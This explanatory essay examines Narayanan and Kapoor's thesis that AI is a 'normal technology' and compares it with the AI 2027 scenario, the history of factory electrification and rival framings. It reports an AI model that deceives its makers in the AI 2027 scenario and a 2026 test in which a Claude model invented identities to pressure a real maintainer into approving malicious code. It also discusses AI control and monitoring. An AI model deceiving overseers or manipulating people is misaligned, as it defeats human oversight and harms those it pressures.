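# What "Normal" Means in the Claim That AI Is a Normal Technology

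## The 2025 essay and the view it opposes

"AI as Normal Technology" is an essay by two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, about how artificial intelligence will change society and how governments should respond. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a centre at Columbia University that works on freedom of speech and the press, published it on 14 April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they group it with electricity and the internet as a general-purpose technology, one that comes into use across most of the economy and reaches people through institutions (firms, professions, courts, regulators) that can govern it. The essay opposes the view that AI will soon become an autonomous agent far more capable than any person, and that the history of earlier technologies therefore offers little guidance.

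When the essay came out, Narayanan was a professor at Princeton and Kapoor a doctoral candidate there. They already had a reputation as debunkers. Their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) and their newsletter of the same name dealt with present-day AI and inflated claims about it. In the new essay, written for a Knight Institute symposium on AI and democratic freedoms, they considered a future with much more advanced AI. Some readers still took it for more debunking, probably in part because of who had written it.

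### Superintelligence and *AI 2027*

Narayanan and Kapoor call the opposing picture the superintelligence view. Some of its adherents expect a golden age and others human extinction, but Narayanan and Kapoor think both groups mistakenly treat AI almost as a separate species. The usual argument for the view rests on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of designing AI systems and each generation speeds up the next. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) explains that this would break the historical pattern, because cars changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets. Thompson also reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gives AI a 60 per cent chance of crossing the self-improvement threshold by 2028.

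The best-known version of the view is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) that appeared eleven days before the essay. It came from the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit whose director, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work on scenario planning at OpenAI. According to the project's *About Us* page, the blogger Scott Alexander volunteered to rewrite the researchers' draft in a more engaging style.

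The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that focuses on building AI that is good at AI research. By early 2026 its models let it make algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster. By June 2027 most of its human researchers can no longer contribute anything useful. In September OpenBrain develops Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. The company runs 300,000 copies of it at about fifty times human thinking speed and makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4 is also deceiving its makers, and a committee has to decide whether to slow down. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending OpenBrain carries on, later systems win the government's trust, and in mid-2030 one of them kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending the committee votes six to four to slow down, outside experts help catch Agent-4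 lying, and the company shuts it down and goes back to older models.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors say the goal of their forecast is predictive accuracy. In November 2025, however, they added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

*AI 2027* can be compared with Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on how new AI abilities spread beyond the laboratory. In the scenario's race ending, the American and Chinese governments, each afraid of the other's weapons, set up special economic zones where they waive red tape and let AI plan the factories. By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million robots a month. The usual obstacles to a new technology exist in *AI 2027*, but governments remove them because they think they are in a military race.

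### Four stages from laboratory to society

Narayanan and Kapoor think the obstacles are much harder to overcome than that. To show where the obstacles lie, they divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages. Invention is developing new AI methods, and innovation is making products from those methods. Adoption is a person, team or firm deciding to use a product. Diffusion is the broader social process by which use spreads, often with changes to organisations, habits and law.

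Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, traces one example from invention to diffusion. The invention is the large language model, a program that learns from an enormous body of text to produce text, including computer code. The innovation is a code editor with such a model built in. Adoption begins when individuals use AI to make simple apps, perhaps one that keeps a family's shopping list. Diffusion leads to what Narayanan calls "extreme personalization", in which software tailored to each user becomes common. Firms that sell one program to millions of people would presumably have to find another business.

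A product can be available to everyone and still go largely unused. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), a follow-up to the essay, gives the example of the "thinking" models in ChatGPT, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Almost a year after OpenAI released them, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose them on any given day. But their use rose dramatically when GPT-5 introduced automatic switching between models. At least some of the lag therefore came from the product's design, which a company can change much faster than people change their working habits.

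### What the four parts argue

In Part I of the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic effects of AI to take decades, because organisations change slowly and errors in consequential work can do serious damage. In earlier research, they and their co-authors had listed about fifty uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, in areas such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most still ran on decades-old statistical techniques, in large part because of safety concerns. For example, the company Epic sold hospitals a tool for detecting sepsis that used, as one of its inputs, whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the condition. The tool looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

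The essay's historical parallel is electricity. For nearly forty years after Edison opened the first central generating station, electric power did little to raise productivity, and the gains came only when factory owners rebuilt their plants around the production line. The essay's figures on AI are more dated than its history. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

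In Part II they describe a world with AI far more advanced than that of 2025, and they dispute the idea of superintelligence itself. They argue that what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and that humans have always gained power by using tools. So they think AI should be compared with people who are themselves using AI, and they expect it to pull far ahead of them only in a few kinds of task, such as chess, where speed of calculation decides the result. They therefore see controlling AI as familiar engineering work: audits, monitoring, limits on what a system can reach, and automatic cut-offs when it crosses a safety threshold. They predict that a growing share of human jobs will consist of such control, much as factory work shifted from manual labour to minding machines.

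Part III covers five kinds of risk: accidents, arms races, misuse, misalignment and harm to society at large. Misalignment, in which a system acts against the intentions of the people who built or use it, is the central fear of the superintelligence view. Narayanan and Kapoor call its catastrophic form the most speculative of the five, because nobody yet knows whether the true risk is above zero. They also argue that the main defences against both misuse and misalignment belong outside the AI model. For example, a model that writes a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud, so protection has to come mainly from mail filters and browsers. They think that if AI is normal technology, inequality, job losses and the concentration of power deserve more attention than a machine takeover.

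"AI as Normal Technology" deliberately leaves out military AI, on the grounds that it involves classified capabilities and its own dynamics and needs a deeper analysis than the essay can give. That is a reasonable limit for an essay, but in *AI 2027* a military race is what overrides regulation and drives the second half of the scenario, so the two works barely overlap on that point.

In Part IV, on policy, Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means building up a society's capacity to absorb and limit harm before the harm occurs. They reject nonproliferation, which limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI. The two approaches conflict. Releasing models openly spreads power and lets defenders use the same tools as attackers, but if superintelligence is a real prospect, open release also makes it harder to contain. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a compromise would work, although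 they list many measures, such as whistleblower protection and better reporting of AI failures, that ought to help whichever side is right.

### A worldview and its reception

Near the start of the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say they are stating a worldview, not defending a single proposition, and they do not reply point by point to the case for superintelligence. They use "worldview" to mean a set of assumptions, vocabulary, readings of evidence and predictions that support one another. For example, a reader who assumes that AI will spread as earlier technologies did will notice how few working hours AI took up in the survey above, while a reader who expects an upheaval will notice the 40 per cent figure, and both will become more confident in their view.

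Argument between the two camps is awkward. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say the *AI 2027* team asked them how the world would look in 2027. They answered that it would look much as it did in 2025. When pressed about 2035 or 2045, they declined to write a scenario because they think human and political choices could lead to very different futures. In a long response to the essay, Scott Alexander treated recursive self-improvement as a crux and was surprised to find so little about it. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that it was not a crux for them, since an AI system that improved its own design would still face the obstacles in the outside world. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement arrives. They also say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely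 wrong than slightly wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor published the guide in September 2025, mainly to correct misreadings of the essay. By then the essay had become, in their words, the most influential thing either of them had done. Within a month of its publication, three opinion pieces in the *New York Times* had discussed it in depth, and *The Economist* had run an article about it. Appearing so soon after *AI 2027* helped it get attention, though they say the timing was a coincidence, set by the date of the symposium. With the guide they renamed their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* and announced a book on the same theme, which they planned to finish in late 2026 and publish in 2027. In February 2026 they and Justin Curl applied the framework to legal services in the newsletter, arguing that AI would not automatically make those services cheaper.

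The superintelligence camp checked its own forecast over the same period. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised this to about 75 per cent. METR, which evaluates AI systems, later estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. In November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all now expect an AI system that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows things down. METR's range was wide (it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the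 historical rate), and Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors. The measurements also concern work inside AI companies, which is the invention stage in Narayanan and Kapoor's scheme.

By late 2026 the phrase had become a label for one side of a public debate. Thompson, who admires the essay but also asks what follows if it is wrong, argues that the most urgent disputes over AI policy come down to whether AI is normal. Others reject the phrase. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) reduces the whole debate to whether AI will eventually do everything a human can do, including managing other AIs. Narayanan and Kapoor would not accept that summary, since they already expect capabilities to keep rising. But the point about management is serious, because an AI that could do the slow work of fitting AI into organisations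 would weaken one of their main reasons for expecting delay.

The phrase has also spread well beyond computer science. In November 2026 the writer Audrey Watters attacked it in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), a talk for a California State University series on AI in education. A few days earlier Lee Vinsel had published *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), his remarks to a roundtable of historians, in the newsletter *How to Think About Technology*. Vinsel argued that people are taking up generative AI in the most normal way imaginable, to the point of being boring. He uses "normal" to mean something close to humdrum, unlike Narayanan and Kapoor.

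## What "normal" asserts: governed by human institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI normal because they think a technology affects people only as people and institutions adopt it, and that those people and institutions can therefore steer it. The claim does not depend on how powerful or strange the technology is. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* summarizes the view as "we should treat AI like we treat other powerful general-purpose technologies".

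Narayanan and Kapoor's fuller version of the thesis has three parts. AI does good or harm when somebody deploys it, not when a laboratory develops it. The path from a new capability to its effects on society is long, so people can intervene at many points. The history of earlier general-purpose technologies is the default guide to what will happen along that path. Narayanan and Kapoor say that anyone who accepts this causal picture subscribes to the normal technology thesis, whatever effects they expect AI to have. They consider the thesis a very weak claim.

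### Deployment and the points of leverage

A model that can pass a bar exam affects a law firm's clients only when the firm starts to rely on the model's drafts. By then the firm has picked a product, decided who checks the work and accepted liability for mistakes. The firm could have made each of those choices differently, and a judge, an insurer or a bar association could have pushed it to.

Narayanan and Kapoor use medicine as their example in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. An American Medical Association survey found that a majority of doctors use AI, but the uses include routine ones such as transcribing dictated notes. In 2024 about 12 per cent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent the year before. Malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation all discourage doctors from handing the decision over to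 AI.

Narayanan said on the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork* that power is a property of both the AI system and its environment, and that the environment "is something that we control" (Berkman Klein Center, *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?*, 2025).

Narayanan and Kapoor use this idea against the fear that a powerful system might take an instruction too literally. They imagine a robot whose owner sends it to the shop for paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips, people will shut it down and redesign it, long before anyone puts such a system in charge of something important. The argument assumes that bad behaviour shows up early, so it doesn't cover a system that behaves well until it has power. Narayanan and Kapoor treat that kind of deception as an engineering problem, and say defenders have an advantage because they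 can examine the inside of the system.

In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that benefits and risks arise "primarily" from deployment, but they dropped the qualifier in the guide five months later. This matters in cases like the one in *AI 2027*, where Agent-4 is already deceiving its makers while it works inside the company. If deployment means release to customers, that danger comes from development. If deployment also includes a company using its own system for its own research, the claim holds, but only a few managers and engineers would have any leverage, and courts, customers and most regulators would find out afterwards.

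### Earlier technologies as the default guide

Narayanan and Kapoor assume that AI is similar enough to past technologies for established patterns to apply "in the absence of specific evidence to the contrary". This is a starting assumption that evidence can overturn. The journalist Ezra Klein made it sound firmer when he introduced Narayanan in The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), describing the pair as arguing that earlier technological revolutions supply "a road map" for AI.

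The technologies that are supposed to provide the guidance form a loose group. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, the economic historians David and Wright (1999) report what they consider the most careful criteria. A general-purpose technology has wide scope for improvement, has a broad range of uses, can go into many products and processes, and strongly complements other technologies. AI seems to meet all four criteria. But the economists who drew them up also included the waterwheel, railways and lasers, and even forms of organisation such as mass production. David and Wright worry that the concept "may be getting out of hand".

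A class this mixed cannot support a detailed forecast, but individual cases in it can show how a technology's effects came about. Narayanan and Kapoor rely most on the case of factory electrification.

### How factories took up electricity

In 1990, firms were buying computers in large numbers, with little effect so far on measured productivity. In "The Dynamo and the Computer", published that year, Paul David argued that the same thing had happened with electricity.

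A steam-powered factory had a single huge engine that turned overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion from the shafts down to the machines. According to a History News Network article on David's paper, owners therefore built their factories on many floors around the engine, with all the belts running at the same speed.

Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations within a few years. Yet in 1900 only 3 per cent of homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical drive in factories, according to David's work as cited in the newsletter article *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*.

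Owners who did switch often began by replacing the steam engine with one giant electric motor. The computer scientist Cal Newport explains in *On the Dynamo and Email* that this saved shovelling coal, but it was hard to keep all the electrical components working. The shafts, belts and crowded floors stayed.

Firms next adopted group drive, in which several motors each turned a section of shafting for a cluster of related machines. They often added these motors to their existing equipment, and group drive remained popular until the 1920s. Firms then moved to unit drive in new plants, giving each machine its own motor.

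Unit drive removed the heavy overhead shafts, so factory walls needed less bracing and owners could put up lighter, single-storey buildings. They could also arrange machines in the order of the work, so that materials moved through faster without doubling back, and alter one department without shutting down the rest. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, the source for much of this account, concluded that electricity's energy savings mattered less than the greater output industry got from each unit of capital and labour.

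Factories had good reasons to delay electrification. David and Wright point out that a steam factory in good working order still made money, so replacing it was not worthwhile. Power from central stations was also expensive until 1914 to 1917, when regional utilities' rates fell substantially in real terms. Politics played a part in the fall, as utilities had largely moved from town to state regulation. Investment also flowed into holding companies that ran whole regional networks. The shift went quickly once firms began building new plants in the favourable conditions of the 1920s. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50 per cent in 1919 to nearly 80 per cent in 1929.

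The workforce changed as well. More than a million Europeans a year had arrived in the United States in the decade before 1914. The war interrupted this immigration, and laws of the early 1920s ended it. Real hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70 per cent higher after 1920 than ten years earlier. Employers hired more selectively, and workers stayed longer. This suited the new electrified factories, where a mistake could be very disruptive and owners had reason to want experienced, reliable people. Workers could also specialise more and use more of their own judgement.

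The gains then came suddenly. For about three decades, manufacturing output had grown less than 1 per cent a year faster than the capital and labour that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929 the gap was more than 5 per cent a year, and productivity growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 major industry groups. Because the acceleration was so widespread, David and Wright look for its cause in electricity and the labour market rather than in inventions in particular trades.

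Their evidence comes mostly from whole industries. Economists know much less about individual factories, because the manuscript records of the Census of Manufacturing did not survive. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) tries to make up for this loss with reports that North Carolina published on its manufacturers between 1905 and 1926.

### What the analogy carries over to AI

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this story that a new technology brings small gains while people fit it into arrangements made for the old one, and larger gains after they rebuild those arrangements. A firm that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is in roughly the position of the factory owner who replaced the steam engine with one big motor. In the guide, they add that AI often speeds up the wrong part of the job, because earlier software has already sped up much of the routine work and the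 remaining delays often come from regulation or some other outside constraint.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the process to take decades, but they do not adopt the forty-year figure or predict that AI will do to offices what electricity did to factories. The core of their thesis is the causal picture, not any particular effect.

The history itself gives reason not to use it to predict a date. In *Computer and Dynamo*, a longer treatment of the argument, David stresses that the passage from one technological regime to the next depends on circumstances and on the order in which things happen. The closing of immigration, for example, had little to do with electric motors, but without it the gains might have come later or been smaller.

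Some differences between AI and electricity suggest that AI could spread faster. Owners of steam-powered factories had already invested in their buildings, whereas a firm that tries an AI system usually has nothing to demolish. The system's maker can also release a new version to hundreds of millions of people almost at once. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this and admit they were wrong to attribute the feeling of unusual speed to a cognitive bias. They still think instant deployment has made diffusion only slightly faster, because people and organisations have as much to learn as before.

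A more awkward difference is that a dynamo could not redesign the factory, whereas a sufficiently capable AI system might do much of the redesigning itself. Narayanan and Kapoor respond, as they do to the point about recursive self-improvement, by pointing to obstacles outside the system. Much of what an organisation knows is tacit, so each sector, and sometimes each firm, has to learn through its own trial and error. Other knowledge requires experiments on people, as in drug testing or economic policy, and societies will limit those. The point about experiments looks solid, but the one about tacit knowledge seems weaker, since an AI system that worked inside a firm for a year could pick up a good deal of it, as a new employee does.

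### Against technological determinism

Technological determinism is the idea that a technology's own logic fixes its effects on society. But someone who understood the electric motor in 1880 could not have worked out the factory of 1929 from it alone, because that factory also depended on who regulated the utilities, on immigration law and on the price of labour. David and Wright reject a purely technological explanation for this reason. They compare the United States with Britain and stress how much institutions and policy affected the chances of improving the quality of the workforce.

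Narayanan and Kapoor reject technological determinism, especially the idea that AI is an agent that determines its own future. In an interview with the publisher Tim O'Reilly, Narayanan said people can make sure AI's path through society is not "governed by the logic of the technology itself".

Some in the superintelligence camp would reject the label of determinist. In *AI 2027*, a human choice, made by a six-to-four committee vote, determines whether the ending is good or bad. But ten people make that choice, more or less once, inside one company, and nobody has another chance if they get it wrong. In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, a very large number of firms, agencies and courts make the decisions over decades.

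Narayanan and Kapoor mostly avoid treating slow diffusion as a law of nature. They note that small drones caught on in the United States after the Federal Aviation Administration settled the rules in 2016, because operators then knew what was allowed. Institutions have also held adoption back in American air traffic control, which still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century despite the obvious drawbacks.

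### "As normal technology", without the article

People often get the essay's title wrong. A host of the podcast Capitalisn't called it "AI is A Normal Technology" in the episode *What Everyone's Getting Wrong About AI with Arvind Narayanan*, and the blogger theahura also added an "a".

Adding "a" to the title "AI as Normal Technology" would make AI sound like a single item, such as a particular engine or app, that a reader could check against a list of normal technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor left it out because they mean the whole family of technologies that people call AI, along with similar ones that go by other names. Their thesis does not depend on large language models. The title also uses "as" rather than "is" to describe a way of looking at AI and dealing with it, which someone can adopt without first settling what AI is.

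Narayanan and Kapoor deny that they are sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones and putting AI with the normal ones. They are setting one way of treating AI against another, in which AI is an exception and history no longer applies. In an ideal world, they write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the title would have been simply "AI as Technology", but they thought that this would not get the contrast across. ("Normal" also has an approving ring, which causes trouble of its own.)

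Some of the wording in "AI as Normal Technology" unhelpfully suggests that a technology could turn out not to be normal. The essay discusses what happens "if AI turns out to be normal technology", and its predictions are meant to show whether AI is behaving like normal technology.

### Four test cases

The word "normal" has to exclude something, even without a list of abnormal technologies. It seems to exclude any technology whose effects on society people can't control, either because it harms people before anyone has adopted it or because nobody can restrict, redesign or withdraw it afterwards.

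Narayanan and Kapoor count the internet as a normal technology. Its effects came through use, which grew gradually. As they remember it, people first tried the internet at work or at a friend's house, waited for computer prices to fall, and then went online over a slow connection with few websites to visit. Legislators also helped adoption by passing the ESIGN Act of 2000, which gave electronic signatures legal force in the United States and made people more willing to trust online business.

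Social media is a harder case. Its feeds run on recommendation algorithms, a kind of AI, and critics blame them for many social ills. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that market forces arguably failed, that TikTok pushed its rivals to rely more on recommendations, and that regulators were slow to act. They explain the failure by comparing it with transport. When a car or plane crashes, investigators can usually trace the fault and the company's reputation suffers at once, but it is extremely hard to show that a feed caused a particular harm, and researchers still disagree. Societies have also had more than a century to develop transport standards, and in the early decades of the car few people thought safety was the manufacturer's job.

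Social media is still normal in their sense, because people could have intervened, though they mostly did not. Calling a technology normal means that institutions are able to govern it, not that they will govern it well. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to turn out like transport and others like social media, so they want governments to start gathering evidence early.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is self-driving cars. The cars improved in a loop, as better technology allowed more driving and more driving produced better data. AlphaZero, which learned chess and other games by playing against itself, went through a similar loop in a few hours. The cars took more than two decades, because developers could not safely put them on the road in large numbers until they had worked well in small numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor also compare four companies, and believe that good safety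 practice caused market success. Waymo was the most cautious and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber, which had a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla was facing lawsuits and regulators' scrutiny when the paper was written, and the outcome was undecided. Four companies are a small sample, but Cruise's loss of its licence, at least, is a clear case of an institution stopping a deployment.

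"AI as Normal Technology" sets military AI aside, and its general argument fits that case badly. The paper argues that countries have little reason to race each other into careless civilian uses, because the accidents would happen mainly at home. It contrasts nuclear power, which had no arms race, with nuclear weapons, which did. Weapons, however, are designed to do harm abroad. The government that deploys them would also have to restrain them, and it acts largely in secret, out of reach of courts and customers. Military AI still does its damage at deployment, and earlier weapons are still a guide to it, but it is doubtful that anyone outside the armed forces could intervene at many points.

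### Other meanings of "normal"

In everyday speech, "normal" means usual or common. Chris Freeland, who introduced Kapoor at an Internet Archive book talk, described the essay's vision of AI as "plain old, boring, normal". Lee Vinsel makes a related point about adoption in How to Think About Technology, describing it as a social process of spreading information and learning. Early adopters show what is possible, and most people wait until a tool is plainly useful. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with much of that. But if "normal" meant common, their main example, electricity, would not qualify, because general-purpose technologies on that scale are rare.

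Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" differently from Thomas Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn used "normal science" for the ordinary work of researchers solving puzzles within a shared framework, until a revolution replaces that framework. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is about what happens outside the laboratory. Even if a revolution in AI methods overturned everything researchers now do, AI would still be normal technology if its effects had to pass through the same institutions.

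The historian Edward Constant came closest to Narayanan and Kapoor's phrase. In *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980), he adapted Kuhn's idea of normal science and used "normal technology" to mean engineers' steady improvement of an accepted design. Constant considered the jet engine a revolution, the opposite of normal technology, because it replaced the piston engine instead of refining it. In Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, however, the jet engine is normal because it reached passengers through airlines, airports and safety regulators.

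The sociologist Charles Perrow used the word in a darker sense in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that in some systems, such as nuclear plants, the parts interact in such complicated ways and depend on one another so tightly that serious accidents are bound to happen. He called these accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, even if they are rare. Perrow also thought that extra safety devices can make a system less safe by adding complexity. Narayanan and Kapoor's ways of controlling AI include circuit breakers and redundant components, so someone who agrees with Perrow could accept that AI is a normal technology and still doubt that these controls would work.

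### AI as social technology

A month before the essay came out, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) offered a rival phrase in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They argued that large models are a way for people to use information that other people have accumulated, and that it is a mistake to see them as intelligent agents. Farrell and Shalizi (2026) developed the social half of the idea in *AI as Social Technology*, written for the Knight Institute, which had also published Narayanan and Kapoor's essay.

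Farrell and Shalizi use "social technology" to mean a systematic way of reorganising relationships among people. Their older examples are markets, bureaucracies and democracy, which all work by simplifying. A price compresses a lot of information about how people made something, and a census category compresses information about many people's lives. Farrell and Shalizi call such a simplification a coarse-graining, and they regard a large language model as another one, which compresses an enormous body of text.

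Every simplification leaves something out, and somebody may lose by it. In nineteenth-century Chicago, grain merchants needed standard grades so that buyers did not have to inspect each load. The elevator owners who bought from farmers could then mix just enough good grain into a poor batch to raise its grade. Farmers felt that the owners were stealing from them, but the system looked technical and the cheating was hard to explain.

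Farrell and Shalizi agree with Narayanan and Kapoor on much. They too place AI in a long industrial history and reject the idea of a machine with goals of its own, and *AI as Social Technology* approvingly quotes Narayanan against the idea that AI could simply replace civil servants. But in *Understanding AI as a social technology* (2025), Farrell complains that Narayanan and Kapoor, as computer scientists, do not have many specific arguments about what the social consequences will be. He also explains slow diffusion in his own way: a new technology may require profound social change, and people fight over which changes should happen and who should benefit. This somewhat undercuts Narayanan's remark that "we" control the environment around AI, since the Chicago farmers and the elevator owners did not form a "we" in any useful sense.

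The two pairs also see institutions differently. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change organisations, but they describe control as institutions governing a technology. Farrell and Shalizi put AI and institutions in the same category and expect each to reshape the other. One of their examples is the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party, which has long struggled to find out what local officials are doing. It has judged them by statistics such as economic growth, which the officials have learned to manipulate. If the leaders turned to reports written by language models, Farrell and Shalizi expect the officials to start falsifying the documents that the models draw on. Whether the leaders would gain or lose control depends on details that nobody can know in advance. They could still regulate AI as strictly as they liked, but they would rely on it for some of their knowledge of their own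 country.

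## What "normal" does not mean: harmless, minor, predictable or slow in research

The normal technology thesis leaves open how harmful AI will be, how large its effects will be, whether anyone can foresee them, and how fast the research will move, because institutions may be able to govern a technology that does great damage or one that nobody can forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that AI is harmless, minor, predictable or slow to improve, which readers tend to infer from the everyday meaning of "normal". Each of these four readings still has some truth in it. The one about research needs the most care, because the essay does argue that AI research has speed limits.

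### Harmless

When a doctor calls a scan normal, the patient is reassured, and the word keeps some of that effect however it is defined. Watters opens her talk against the phrase by quoting the passage in which Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal, so she knows what they mean. She objects to the phrase's rhetorical effect, which a definition can't really fix because far more people hear the phrase than read the essay.

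Narayanan and Kapoor's tone on policy encourages the misreading. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Narayanan was breezier in his World Bank slides, where he answered a question about how prepared societies are for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track."

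But Narayanan and Kapoor also list many harms that AI could cause if they are right, including lasting discrimination, massive job losses in particular occupations, worse working conditions, greater inequality, mass surveillance, the concentration of power and the decline of the free press. These harms come from people and organisations using AI to advance their own interests, with AI amplifying existing instabilities in society. They can occur even when the AI works as intended, as when an employer uses software to time its warehouse staff more closely.

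"AI as Normal Technology" uses the Industrial Revolution as its precedent. Industrialization crowded people into cities, brought harsh working conditions and exploitation, and provoked socialism and Marxism. Steam power was a normal technology by the paper's definition, so calling AI normal does not imply that it will be harmless.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare their list with the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between "decisive" existential risk, from an overt AI takeover, and "accumulative" existential risk, from a gradual build-up of AI-caused damage. All three are interested in gradual damage, but Kasirzadeh's account still relies largely on attackers, such as hackers, while Narayanan and Kapoor worry simply about "the current path of capitalism". They doubt that these harms threaten human survival but still call them extremely serious.

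Readers who take "normal" as reassurance have a better case about machine takeover. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They mean that further observation could settle whether the risk is real, not that its odds are small. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't. The 2 per cent reflected only the limits of the astronomers' measurements, and further observations settled the matter. Nuclear war is different, because no amount of observation today would show whether one will happen in the next decade.

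The asteroid comparison only partly fits. Astronomers could look again without endangering anyone, seven years before the possible impact, but with AI the most informative observation might be an accident.

In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm. The episode fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a badly behaved system will fail its early tests, but the test had already reached a real person who had nothing to do with it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

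In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor make one of their most reassuring claims, that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They also point out that this safety argument barely overlaps with their economic one, so a reader can accept that AI will change the economy slowly and still think they are much too relaxed about control.

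### Minor

*The Economist* asked in a headline whether AI was "just" a normal technology, and the added "just" makes the claim sound smaller than it is. Narayanan was still correcting that impression in July 2026. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) said that AI is not "just like a hammer or a toothbrush" and put it on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor write in the guide that only in Silicon Valley could anyone take their view for scepticism. They think their expectations about AI and work are at the more aggressive end of the range among economists who study the subject.

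Those expectations are quite radical, above all the forecast that more and more human work will be the control of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate how this might happen with truck driving, which the scholar Karen Levy has studied. Besides driving, a trucker keeps food at the right temperature, inspects the truck twice a day, makes repairs, talks to customers, handles paperwork and may spend hours moving the truck around a yard. Levy expects machines to take over highway driving long before the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor add that somebody has to specify what an AI system should do, and this is a surprisingly large part of the job, as anyone who has hired outside software developers knows.

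They also think full automation keeps moving further away. Once a machine can do a task, the task becomes cheap, and people move on to tasks that machines can't yet do, including some that don't exist today. On that view, machines could one day do everything people do now, and people would still have work.

The weak point in Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast about jobs is whether people will remain good at controlling AI. theahura argues that AI companies can simply pay people to record themselves doing any task, including managing other AI systems, and train on the recordings. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that handing over whole jobs makes AI harder to follow and more dangerous, and that poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to make business sense. Their answer holds only while human supervision catches errors. They concede that in chess, a person teamed with a computer can hardly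 do better than accept the computer's move, so their forecast depends on most work being unlike chess in this respect.

Narayanan has since moved some way towards the critics on the size of the change, though not on its speed. In the abstract for a Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) seminar in May, he wrote that the possibility of AI automating most cognitive labour "is worth taking seriously", but he still expected the effects to unfold over decades. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) drew the distinction as a chart in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, when they announced a new research organisation. One axis is how seriously a person takes AI's power to transform society, and the other is how seriously they take the bottlenecks between AI and its effects. People who call AI minor are low on the first axis, while Narayanan and his co-authors want to be high on both.

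Although "normal" does not mean minor, someone planning next year's budget can reasonably act as though AI were minor if the changes take decades. Narayanan comes close to admitting this on one of his World Bank slides, which has the forecast that in work "everything will change yet mostly stay the same". The changes matter much more to a student choosing a career. In his Seoul talk, Narayanan described people in Silicon Valley who are trying to get rich before their skills become worthless. He thinks they may be wasting the best time in history to learn.

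### Predictable

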